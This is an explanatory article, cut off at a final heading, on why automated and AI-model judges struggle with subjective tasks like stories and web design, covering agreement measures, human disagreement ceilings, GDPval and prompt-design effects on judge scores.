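# Limits of automated evaluation for subjective tasks and the role of human feedback

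## What makes a task subjective, and how agreement between judges is measured

Automated evaluation uses programs and AI models, instead of people, to grade an AI system's output. It works best when the output can be checked against an answer key, as with a sum or a program that should sort a list. Much of what people now ask AI systems to make, such as short stories, web pages and research proposals, has no answer key. A task is subjective when its output has no answer key and competent judges can reasonably differ about it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) gives almost the same definition for text labelling, where people hold "diverse valid beliefs" about the correct label. The word "valid" matters because two people who disagree about the ending of a story may both be right, which isn't possible when they disagree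 about a sum.

An AI system might produce two versions of a landing page for a neighbourhood bicycle repair shop, and two versions of a 300-word story about sisters clearing out their late father's garage. Version A of the page is white and plain, with the prices and a booking button at the top. Version B opens with a dark, full-width photograph and the shop's name in huge letters, with the button underneath. In version A of the story, the two sisters reconcile. Version B of the story ends while one of them is still holding a box.

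Each commission comes with a brief, the instructions that say what the piece must contain and do. A program can check much of the brief, such as whether the page loads, whether pressing the booking button brings up a form, and whether the story has fewer than 300 words. It cannot determine whether the page looks distinctive or whether the story's ending works.

Some questions fall in between, because they have an answer but take a reader to find it. Examples are whether a page makes clear, in whatever words, what a puncture repair costs, and whether a story lets the reader know that the father is dead. Needing a reader does not make a task subjective, though such questions are easily mistaken for matters of taste. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on 100 everyday tasks, has only ten tasks whose output a fixed program can verify. The other 90 ask for things like a note, a reply or an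 edited file. Searching for exact strings grades these poorly, so an AI model grades them against short true-or-false statements, most of which have a right answer.

### Kinds of evaluator

Five kinds of evaluator could look at the pages and the stories. In rough order of cost:

| Evaluator | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | A fixed program tests one property and returns pass, fail or a number | Does the page load? Is the story under 300 words? |
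| Text or image metric | A formula measures how closely an output resembles a reference or a description | How many phrases does the story share with a professional's? How near is a screenshot to the words "well-designed shop page"? |
| Model judge | An AI model scores an output or chooses between two | Which ending works better, and why? |
| Lay rater | A person without special training gives an opinion | Which page would you rather book from? |
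| Expert | A designer, editor or other professional gives an opinion | Would you put your name to this page? |

Model judges come in two main forms. An off-the-shelf judge is a general-purpose model prompted to judge. A reward model is trained on human preferences specifically to predict which output people will prefer.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into three broader categories, code, models and humans, and compares their strengths and weaknesses. Code graders are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they reject valid answers that do not match the expected pattern. Model graders can handle free-form output, but their grades vary from run to run and need to be calibrated against human grades. Human judgement remains the standard, but it is slow and expensive.

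Model judges cost much less than human judges. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, paid people $20 to judge 20 questions, or $1 a question. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges that cost between 15 cents and $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input. Two 300-word stories and some instructions come to about a thousand tokens, which would cost about half a cent to process with the most expensive of those models. Professionals don't always cost more than other human judges. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, paid professional designers $15.55 an hour, while Zheng and colleagues' raters, mostly graduate students, earned around $35.

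### Scores and comparisons

A judge can score each output separately (absolute scoring) or say which of two outputs is better (pairwise comparison). Absolute scoring takes far fewer judgements when there are many outputs. A hundred stories need 100 scores, while comparing every pair would take 4,950 judgements. However, Zheng and colleagues point out that separate scores can miss subtle differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes.

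Judges also differ in how they use a scale. Peng and colleagues let designers say that one screen was "better" or "much better" than another. One designer used the stronger option in 0.17% of judgements and another in 93.67%. A "much better" from the first designer is therefore far more informative than one from the second, and averaging their ratings would hide this. Asking judges only to pick a winner avoids the problem, which is one reason so much of the evidence on subjective work comes from paired comparisons. Whether judges may declare a tie also matters, since measured agreement among the same judges can vary greatly with how ties are handled.

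### Agreement rate, kappa and alpha

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Its weakness is that guessing produces agreement too. Two people who toss coins over the landing pages will match half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, takes that part out:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

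Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at the level of chance gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value. Chance agreement depends on each judge's share for each verdict, meaning the fraction of the time the judge uses it. It is the product of the two judges' shares for a verdict, summed over all the verdicts.

In a study by Peng and colleagues, for example, 20 designers compared the same 600 pairs of AI-generated phone screens, with no option of a tie. On average, two designers chose the same winner in 62.4% of pairs. The designers picked screen A about 48.8% of the time and screen B about 51.2%, so two designers choosing at random at those rates would agree in 0.488² + 0.512², or 50%, of cases. Kappa is then (0.624 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.248. Unlike the raw 62.4%, this shows that the designers' agreement was about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

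Chance agreement between two judges rises above 50% when both give the same verdict most of the time. *ShellBench* tested its model judge against people on 278 true-or-false decisions, of which the judge passed 198 and the people passed 202. At those pass rates, guessing alone would give about 60% agreement, so the observed 89.9% corresponds to a kappa of 0.75. Kappa does not show whether the judge's passes are more reliable than its fails. People confirmed 186 of its 198 passes (94%) but only 64 of its 80 fails (80%).

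Kappa compares two raters who label the same items. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so, as with kappa, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. *Rating Roulette* (2025) prefers alpha for model judges because it handles varying numbers of raters and missing ratings, and can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

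That last property affects the designers' results. When they only choose a winner, their alpha and kappa are both 0.248. On the four-way question, which adds "much better" at both ends, alpha drops to 0.104 if every mismatch counts equally. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), which reports the same agreement rates, also gives an alpha of 0.265 that accounts for the order of the four options. Much of the apparent drop came from designers who preferred the same screen but differed in how strongly they preferred it.

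Alpha can also measure how well one judge agrees with itself over repeated runs, but a high score is not evidence that the judge is good. In tests by Norman and colleagues, a small model, Qwen 3 8B, had the highest alpha of any judge across repeated runs (0.992), yet it changed its verdict on 19% of pairs when the two answers swapped places.

Low agreement can come from careless judges or from a question that leaves room for different answers. An experiment by Röttger and colleagues shows how much the question matters. They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and agreed 73.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.20. (This kappa is lower than the designers', even though the percentage is higher, because chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, calculating back from the formula.) The second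 group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and agreed 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group, given only a short definition, did no better than the first, with a kappa of 0.15.

So subjectivity depends on the question as well as the material. Anthropic advises developers to refine any test task on which two experts would not independently reach the same verdict, and the guidelines did this for the Twitter posts. But the people in that group learned to apply somebody else's written view of what is hateful, without coming to agree on it themselves. Similarly, if a rule defined a distinctive page as one with a full-width photograph, judges would agree almost perfectly on the two landing pages, but the rule would not settle whether version B is distinctive.

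### What counts as a correct verdict

Saying that a model judge is right 70% of the time requires a standard for what counts as right. Without an answer key, the standard is usually the majority choice of a group of people, the choice of an expert, or the choice of the particular person the work is for. For the landing page, these might be twenty passers-by, a senior designer and the owner of the repair shop, and they may not all choose the same version.

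A model that matches the majority can agree with people more often than they agree with one another, without having better taste than any of them. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so human agreement is one third. A model that answers A agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement with humans is two thirds.

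An expert's verdict avoids the averaging and brings in training and experience, but it depends on which expert one asks, and professionals often disagree, as the designers' kappa suggests. For commissioned work, the most natural standard is the judgment of the person it is meant for, which is also the hardest standard for a general judge to meet. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) checked how often the majority of a human panel picked the same piece of code as the programmer who had asked for it. The panel matched the programmer in 83.3% of cases for code completion, 70.0% for code written in a chat and 66.7% for edits on instruction, though these figures rest on an overlap set of only 30 examples. Even a model that reproduced the panel's choices perfectly would have differed from the programmer in up to a third of cases. Peng and colleagues found the same problem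 in training. A model that learned from one designer's choices predicted that designer better than a model that learned from everyone's, even with a twentieth of the examples.

There is also a case for not requiring a single correct verdict. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) concedes that where preferences are subjective, the target may have to be a distribution over human judgements, such as "60% prefer A". In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable, because forcing a choice between two acceptable answers hides that both were acceptable. When they had five commercial models rate the toxicity of text, the model that looked best under the usual single-label method performed 34% worse than the one their method selected.

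*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and deliberately avoids agreement measures, because it holds that a gold standard for subjective preferences leads to a paradox. It also warns anyone who adopts distributions as the target that a model can reproduce the overall spread of human opinion without having learned what influences people's opinions in a specific case. To be useful for the two stories, a judge has to predict how readers will divide over these two endings, not just how readers divide in general.

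### From word overlap to model judges

For years, the standard automatic measures of text quality counted the words an output shared with a reference text. BLEU, from 2002, scores a machine translation by the word sequences it shares with professional translations of the same passage, and ROUGE, from 2004, does something similar for summaries. Both give higher scores to outputs that resemble the reference, but two good stories on the same subject might share hardly a phrase. Zheng and colleagues judged such metrics ineffective for open-ended questions and tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as the judge instead. Their test, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, and 58 people cast about 3,000 votes on the answers of six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and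 63%. The headline result, over 80% agreement and on par with agreement between humans, did much to make model judges the usual way of grading open-ended output.

That headline figure is an average over eight categories with ten questions each, and only writing and roleplay ask for creative work. The others are extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. A judge that agreed with people 90% of the time in those six and 55% of the time in the two creative ones would still average 81%. The real judge showed signs of such unevenness. When the order of the two answers was swapped, its verdict stayed the same in 86% of comparisons for mathematics and coding but in only 42% for writing. The figure was 68% for roleplay and 36% for the humanities, so the weakness seems to be associated with open questions generally, not just fiction.

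Average agreement also depends on which models are compared. GPT-4 agreed with people 70% of the time when the two models were about equally good and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. Choosing between two competent versions of a landing page is like the first case, so agreement there would be close to 70%.

Better models have changed these results less than one might expect. In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, including the newest models at the time, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or minimized. Agreement with people ranged from 79% to 85%, and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason for the gap between the two measures, can explain only part of it, because with three possible verdicts and chance agreement at one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The percentages also leave out pairs that people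 called ties, while kappa appears to include them. The 2023 figures are consistent with this, since 66% agreement with ties included, against 33% by chance, gives a similar kappa of 0.49.

On JudgeBench, a test whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, kappa rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o (2024) to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, the same two models scored 0.45 and 0.49. Part of the reason for the smaller gain must be that the human voters contradict each other, so no judge can match all of their votes.

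Judges agree with people less often on tests that contain only subjective tasks than on mixed tests. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), judges pick the better of two pieces of writing. The best off-the-shelf judge chose the piece that people preferred in 68.7% of English pairs. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did so in 48.1%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

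## Why competent people disagree, and the limit this sets on any automatic judge

Human judgments conflict outside MT-Bench as well. *Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2026), an overview of research on creativity and AI, treats disagreement among people as a central difficulty in measuring creativity. Such disagreement limits the score an automatic judge can reach, and an agreement rate is enough to roughly estimate that limit.

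### What professional designers disagree about

Peng and colleagues recruited 20 designers, all with at least a year of professional experience in interface design, to choose the better of two phone screens. The designers agreed with each other 62.4% of the time (an alpha of 0.25). Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated the screens from 100 written descriptions, with four screens for each description. The designers compared only screens made from the same description, so the two screens in a pair always had the same job, such as logging a user in, and differed only in how they did it.

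Agreement depended on the type of screen. It was highest on forms, at 72%, and between 66% and 68% on lists, phone dialers and search pages. On login screens, cameras, media players and pages of terms and conditions it was only 54% to 57%, not much better than chance. Peng and colleagues suggest that designers agree more about structured layouts with one clear main action, and less about screens that are visually complex or do many things. That explanation fits cameras and media players better than login screens, which are among the simplest screens. Perhaps most versions of a login screen work well enough that designers can choose between them only on style.

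Designers also had stronger preferences where they agreed more. Across the 20 types of screen, the agreement rate correlated with the share of "much better" verdicts at 0.77. Some of the disagreement on login screens may therefore come from pairs in which the designers saw little difference, since the study did not allow ties.

To find out why votes split, Peng and colleagues went back to the same designers, 13 of whom took part again. Each wrote a short explanation of their earlier choice for 106 pairs on which the vote had been 11 to 9 or closer. GPT-5 then grouped the 1,378 explanations, and four trade-offs kept coming up:

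- Density: some designers wanted a calm screen with a few options, and others wanted more plans or help channels visible at once.
- Light or dark theme: some found light, neutral colours legible and trustworthy, while others found dark or saturated ones more premium and expressive.
- Decoration: large photographs and illustrations added warmth for some designers and distracted others from the task.
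- Prominence of actions: some wanted a single high-contrast button and almost nothing else, which others considered underpowered.

The two landing pages for the bicycle repair shop differ in at least theme, decoration and the prominence of the booking button.

Designers who disagreed often noticed the same feature, such as an almost empty screen, and valued it differently, so their disagreements don't seem to be just slips. Their explanations are imperfect evidence of what drove the choices, though. The designers could see their earlier verdicts as they wrote, so they may have been justifying them after the fact, and a model grouped the explanations.

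### The ceiling on a single verdict

Suppose that each pair of screens has a consensus winner, and that each designer independently picks it with probability p. Two designers agree if both pick the winner or both miss it:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this equal to 0.624 and solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.624 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.75

So even a judge that always gave the consensus answer would match an individual designer only three times in four. The same formula gives a ceiling of about 83% for forms and between 64% and 69% for the types of screen designers disagreed about most.

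Current models are well below this ceiling. In tests by Peng and colleagues, GPT-5, given no examples, predicted an individual designer's choice 57.7% of the time, less often than another designer would have made the same choice. Human disagreement would keep any general judge below 90% on these pairs, but it doesn't account for a score as low as GPT-5's.

The ceiling applies when developers score a judge against individuals. If they score it against the majority vote instead, a judge that always matches the majority gets 100%, however many designers were outvoted.

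The derivation assumes only two possible verdicts, that designers choose independently, and that p is the same for every pair. The last assumption is clearly false here. If p were 0.75 for every pair, votes of 11 to 9 or closer would occur on about 4% of pairs, or 24 of the 600, but Peng and colleagues found at least 106. Some pairs must therefore have divided designers almost evenly while others had a clear winner.

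This kind of variation lowers the ceiling. In the most extreme case, all designers would agree on 24.8% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. Their average agreement would still be 62.4%, because two designers would always agree on the first group and agree half the time on the second. But a judge that always knew the majority's choice would also match them only 62.4% of the time, since any verdict on an evenly split pair is wrong for half of the designers. The true ceiling is therefore between 62.4% and the 75% given by the formula.

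Designers' verdicts are not independent if the designers confer or have all been influenced by the same fashion. They would then agree more often and the formula would give a higher ceiling, but that ceiling would apply only to judges predicting that particular group's verdicts.

Suppose designers have stable, different tastes. Three quarters always prefer light screens, one quarter always prefer dark ones, and every pair offers one of each. Two designers then agree 62.5% of the time, and a judge that always picks the light screen matches 75% of verdicts, almost exactly as before. But now all its misses fall on the designers who prefer dark screens, and it is wrong for them every time.

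A judge given each designer's group would score 100%, so the 75% ceiling holds only for judges that give everyone the same verdict. A judge that predicts a particular person's taste is limited instead by how consistently that person would repeat their own choices. If a designer shown the same pairs again made the same choice 80% of the time, the ceiling for a judge predicting that designer's choices would be about 89% by the formula.

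### How close an automated grader comes to experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared an automated grader with experts on a much wider range of work. GDPval is OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. One task asks for a one-page plan showing where a touring band's microphones, amplifiers and monitors go on stage. Such work can contain plain errors, but the expert graders also considered its structure, style and appearance.

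For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, professionals from the relevant occupation compared pieces of work without being told who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because models have recognisable habits. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

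Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time. A tie from one grader and a win from the other counts as half an agreement, so these figures are not directly comparable with the designers' 62.4%. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader's agreement with experts as only five percentage points below the experts' agreement with one another, which makes the grader sound nearly as good as an expert.

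The formula suggests a larger gap. Agreement of 70.8% implies that an expert matches the consensus about 82% of the time. If the grader matches it with probability g, it agrees with an expert when both match it or both miss it, so 0.82g + 0.18(1 − g) = 0.657, and g is about 74%. This estimate is rough, because there are ties and some comparisons are harder than others. But it shows that a five-point gap in agreement can correspond to a gap of about eight points in how often each matches the consensus, because the experts' own inconsistency hides part of the difference. If the experts' 70.8% is taken at face value, the ceiling on a grader's agreement with an expert could be as high as 82%, rather than 71%.

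The grader agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's more capable models, where developers would most want to rely on it. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. Experts agreed most with each other, and with the grader, about work by less capable models, because that work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. An average over strong and weak models therefore makes the grader look more reliable than it is at comparing good pieces of work of similar quality.

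The grader also had practical weaknesses. It had no internet access, could run only Python code, and had trouble with sounds other than speech. It lacked some fonts, so certain documents looked different than they would on an ordinary computer. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks for such reasons. Engineers can fix faults like these without improving the grader's judgment of quality. The researchers still recommended comparison by human experts and did not consider the grader a full substitute.

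The version of *GDPval* presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, kept the 220 public tasks and the automated grading service (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis has since continued to run the tasks on new models under the name GDPval-AA, with models instead of professionals as judges. Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge at first, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In June 2026 a panel of three models replaced it, and a score of about 1000 then represented the work of human experts, according to *GDPval-AA v2* on systems-analysis.ru.

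Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 as the current panel. One of them decides each comparison alone, and Gemini handles any task with audio or video. The scale also no longer starts from human work. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 and ranks other models relative to it. Claude Opus 5.5 leads at 1866. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

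The current ranking is based on the judgments of three AI models. The 66% agreement with experts is for a different grader, from 2025, and the current panel could agree with experts more or less often.

### Measurement error or legitimate difference

People may disagree because some of them are making mistakes. In that case one of the two screens really is better, and some designers miss it because they are tired, careless or inexperienced. People may also want different things, and each be right about what they want. Or they may find the two screens equally good, so a forced choice comes down to chance.

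If designers disagree because some of them are mistaken, collecting more votes makes the majority more likely to be right. Five designers who were each right 75% of the time, independently, would produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. If they disagree because their tastes differ, more votes only give a more precise measure of how many people prefer each option. Likewise, a judge that matches individual designers 75% of the time might be perfect if the mismatches are all designers' mistakes, but if they are differences in taste, it might be giving bad advice to a quarter of the people it serves.

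In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues argue that some creative standards are shared and others are legitimately personal. They collected about 15,000 comparisons, ratings and written comments from 28 professionals in 13 countries. The professionals judged landing pages, desktop applications, advertising images, brand images and product videos at three stages: exploring ideas, developing a mock-up and refining a nearly finished piece. They chose between outputs and rated how well each followed its prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked.

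The professionals largely agreed about technical correctness and visual hierarchy, which is the use of size, position and contrast to show what matters most, but they disagreed about aesthetic direction and conceptual risk. They also agreed more about whether an output followed its prompt than about its visual appeal. One advertising image got appeal scores from 1 to 4 out of 5, with one professional calling it "editorial and stylish" and another thinking it looked cheap.

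How much the professionals agreed also depended on the stage of the work. Hopkins and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement on advertising images rose from 0.35 at the ideas stage to 0.55 at refinement, as more comments turned to checkable matters such as typography. Agreement on landing pages fell from 0.48 to 0.33. By the refinement stage, all four models were producing working pages, and the professionals increasingly explained their choices by personal preference.

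If that pattern is general, better models will make people's verdicts harder to predict. Once every landing page loads, reads clearly and has its button in a sensible place, people can choose between them only by taste. GDPval's experts likewise agreed least about the work of the strongest models. The limit on how well an automatic judge can predict people's verdicts would then fall as the work improves, even if the judge itself stayed just as good.

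Hopkins and colleagues' evidence is thinner than 15,000 judgements suggests, because only about five people evaluated each kind of work. The researchers acknowledge that this limits the statistical significance of the results. For landing pages, alpha ranged from −0.08 to 0.21 across models and stages, so agreement was sometimes below chance. Careless ratings could produce such numbers as easily as differences in taste, and the main evidence for taste is the written comments. The researchers all work at Contra, a company whose network of freelance creatives supplied the evaluators. Contra benefits if developers conclude that they need professional taste, and its *Human Creativity Benchmark* page promotes the network's "verified creative experts" as people whose votes will shape AI tools.

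### Hume on better and worse judges

Peng and colleagues open their paper with David Hume's line that beauty exists only in the mind and "each mind perceives a different beauty". In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), the line is part of a view that Hume describes in order to qualify it. He accepts that beauty depends on how people respond to things but denies that every response is equally good. He says that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who claimed that a molehill was as high as a mountain.

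Hume illustrates the difference between judges with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is empty and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom. The two men disagreed, but both had noticed something real that the others had missed.

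According to Hume, a good critic has good sense and delicate perception, has practised, has compared many works, and is free of prejudice. The joint verdict of such critics is his standard of taste. We can check at least some of these qualities without first deciding which works are good. This helps answer the objection that the standard is circular if we recognise good critics by their liking for good works and good works by the approval of good critics. Finding the key in the cask confirmed the tasters' perception without anyone having to decide whether the wine was good. Similarly, an evaluator can test whether a designer notices misaligned text, find out how many interfaces they have worked on, and hide which model made each screen to reduce prejudice.

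Hume accepts that good critics will sometimes disagree, because differences in temperament, and in the customs of their age and country, lead to different preferences without either side being at fault. A young man may love Ovid, while an older one prefers Horace or Tacitus. Applied to design or writing, Hume's view supports giving more weight to better judges while accepting that some disagreement will remain among them, though he doesn't specify how much.

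### Telling error from taste

The most direct way to measure that remainder is to ask the same person again. An evaluator could show designers the same pairs a few weeks later with the two screens swapped, so that a habit of choosing the left one does not look like consistency. If every disagreement came from random mistakes, designers would agree with their earlier selves no more often than with a colleague, or 62.4% of the time. If it all came from stable tastes, they would repeat nearly every choice. Peng and colleagues had each designer judge each pair only once, so their data cannot show how much disagreement comes from each source, though they noticed designers sometimes changing their minds before answering.

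For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues took work by GPT-5 that an expert had judged worse than a professional's and had other experts compare the two. In about 23% of the ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's work. This shows how much a verdict can depend on who gives it, but not whether the first expert had overlooked something or wanted something different.

Discussion can help separate disagreements caused by a mistake from those caused by different preferences. A reader who did not notice that one sister is still holding a box at the end of the story may change their verdict when someone points it out, but a reader who noticed the box and wanted the sisters to reconcile probably will not. People also give way to confident colleagues, so agreement after discussion does not prove that the original disagreement came from a mistake.

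Researchers can also test whether a person's past choices help predict their future ones. If disagreement were only noise, a model trained on one designer's choices would have no personal preferences to learn, and would do worse than a model trained on far more data from everyone. Peng and colleagues tried this with UIClip, a model that scores a screenshot by how well it matches a description of a well-designed screen. They trained a separate copy on each designer's 360 choices and another on all 7,200 choices from the 20 designers, then tested the copies on pairs that none of them had seen.

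| Training data for UIClip | Predicts which screen the designer chose | Also predicts how strongly |
|---|---|---|
| One designer's 360 choices | 60.2% | 34.4% |
| 360 choices drawn from all designers | 56.7% | 32.8% |
| All 7,200 choices | 57.5% | 41.2% |

The personal models predicted the winner better than the model trained on everyone, which means at least some of the disagreement must come from stable taste. UIClip scores each screen separately, so its advantage cannot come from learning that a designer tends to choose the screen on the left. But the personal models were worse at predicting the exact answer on the four-way scale.

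The effect is also small. The personal models led by 2.7 percentage points on 120 test pairs, which all the designers shared. Personal examples helped GPT-5 even less. It predicted 58.9% of choices when its prompt included eight of the designer's own past judgements, and 57.6% with eight judgements averaged over all the designers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference was 0.4 points.

Taste may explain more of the disagreement than these results show, because a model can fail to learn a person's real preferences. Each designer spent only about 90 minutes giving judgements, and Peng and colleagues did not test how much more data a good personal model would need.

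## How well AI models judge writing and other creative work

Disagreement among people limits how well any judge can score, but it did not explain GPT-5's poor predictions of designers' choices. Tests on stories, advertising ideas and research pitches show more of what model judges get wrong, and how much the results depend on how a developer asks for the verdict.

### From prompt to verdict

To have a model judge the two stories about the sisters, a developer writes a prompt with instructions, the brief, and one or both stories. The developer asks for either a score on a scale or a choice between A and B. The model may write some reasoning before giving its verdict, which a program then extracts from the reply. When the model is choosing between two stories, a careful developer runs the prompt twice, swapping the order of the stories the second time.

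A language model acting as a judge writes its reply one token at a time, each based on the ones before it, so its written reasoning can affect the verdict only if it comes first. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) told their judges to give their reasoning before choosing the better of two stories. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) asked for a score first and a short justification after it, so the justification could not have changed the score.

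Some AI judges choose between two responses without generating any text. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) ended their prompt with "The more creative response is Response" and read the probabilities the model gave to A and B as the next token. This method also measures the strength of the preference, since a probability of 0.9 for A indicates a stronger preference than 0.55.

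A common kind of reward model, called a Bradley–Terry model, gives each story a single number, r. The probability that people prefer story A is then

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

One kind of reward model gives each story a score, and people should choose a story that scores 1 point higher than another about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. A generative reward model instead writes out its choice, often after critiquing both stories.

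### People and a model rate 200 stories

Tutone and colleagues took 100 short stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, where users post stories in response to a premise. They had five recent models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, write 20 more each. Without knowing who wrote each story, 115 volunteers rated stories from 1 to 5 on eleven dimensions, including originality, surprise, elaboration (richness of detail) and overall creativity.

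Seven automatic metrics were almost useless as substitutes for these ratings, with most correlations between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index, which measures how little of a text's wording already appears on the web, had a correlation of 0.07 with people's ratings of creativity. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, had weak negative correlations with nearly every dimension, so if anything, readers slightly preferred the more predictable stories.

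The model judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that Meta released in late 2024. It rated each dimension in a separate conversation, so that a high score for fluency would not raise the score for originality. These are some of the average scores:

| Dimension | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
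| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |

The judge gave every AI story full marks on six of the eleven dimensions. People's average ratings were also higher for the AI stories on every dimension except surprise, but the difference between the two groups was significant only for authenticity and elaboration. The judge's ratings therefore mostly matched the direction of people's ratings but showed a clear gap where people's showed little or none.

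The Llama judge favoured AI prose in general over forum prose, perhaps only because it was more polished. Tutone and colleagues call this a self-preference bias, but none of the five AI writers was a Llama model.

The judge also ranked the human-written stories differently from people. Kendall's tau, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones, was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge's creativity scores followed elaboration most closely, whereas people's followed novelty, originality, surprise and value more closely.

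Each story received only 2.21 human ratings on average, though, so the ratings are an unreliable standard. If two readers' ratings typically correlated at 0.25, even a judge that knew the average opinion of all readers would correlate at only about 0.65 with the average of so few ratings. The correlation of 0.23 for creativity is therefore less bad than it looks, but this much noise would not lower a good judge's correlation to 0.01. The volunteers were 91% native Italian speakers, and anyone who read in Italian saw the human stories in Gemini 3 Pro's translation, which may have made those stories read more like the AI ones.

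### How much the scale and the prompt matter

The five-point scale explains some of the judge's failure, because scores can't show which story is better if every story gets a 5. Even the human-written stories averaged 4.90 for creativity, which is what 90 fives and 10 fours would produce, so the ranking depends on a handful of stories. For the volunteers, a 5 meant "excellent", but the judge's prompt defined it as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect". A competent but ordinary story might meet that definition, so the prompt probably encouraged high marks.

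But a ceiling cannot explain the preference for AI stories, because it shrinks the gap between two groups of good scores. Nor does it explain the results for usefulness, meaning how well a story fits its premise. There the judge had plenty of room to vary its scores, and they still had no significant correlation with people's. (The prompt had no separate field for the premise, so the judge may have had to guess.)

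Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested the effect of such choices directly, though not on creative work. They combined ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with four scales and three levels of prompt detail. Each of the 120 judges rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 for toxicity. Ten people also rated each sentence in the sentiment set (alpha 0.86), and 15 people rated each one in the toxicity set (alpha 0.68).

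Changing one design choice shifted a judge's average score by more than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale in 3% of cases for sentiment and 28% for toxicity. The choice of rating scale alone could shift toxicity ratings by up to 0.93 points. Most of that shift came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which judges rated sentences as too toxic, perhaps because 0 looks like a neutral verdict instead of a midpoint. Finer scales, such as 0 to 100, slightly reduced the average error per sentence, from 0.55 to 0.44 points.

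Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that a judge's design, meaning the choice of model, scale and wording, matters more as tasks become more subjective. Two rating tasks are weak evidence for a trend, but the results of a third task are consistent with it. When judges marked exam answers as right or wrong, switching models changed 4% of verdicts overall and 37% on the ambiguous items. Agreement about toxicity was still far higher than the designers' agreement about phone screens (an alpha of 0.25), so if the trend continues, design could matter a great deal for a judge of stories or web pages.

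No model was the best judge under every design. GLM-5.3 ranked first of the ten under four of the toxicity designs and ninth under two others, so a ranking of judges based on a single prompt may depend as much on the prompt as on the models. Averaging the scores of three different models reduced their deviation from people's ratings by over a third.

### Choosing the better of two pieces

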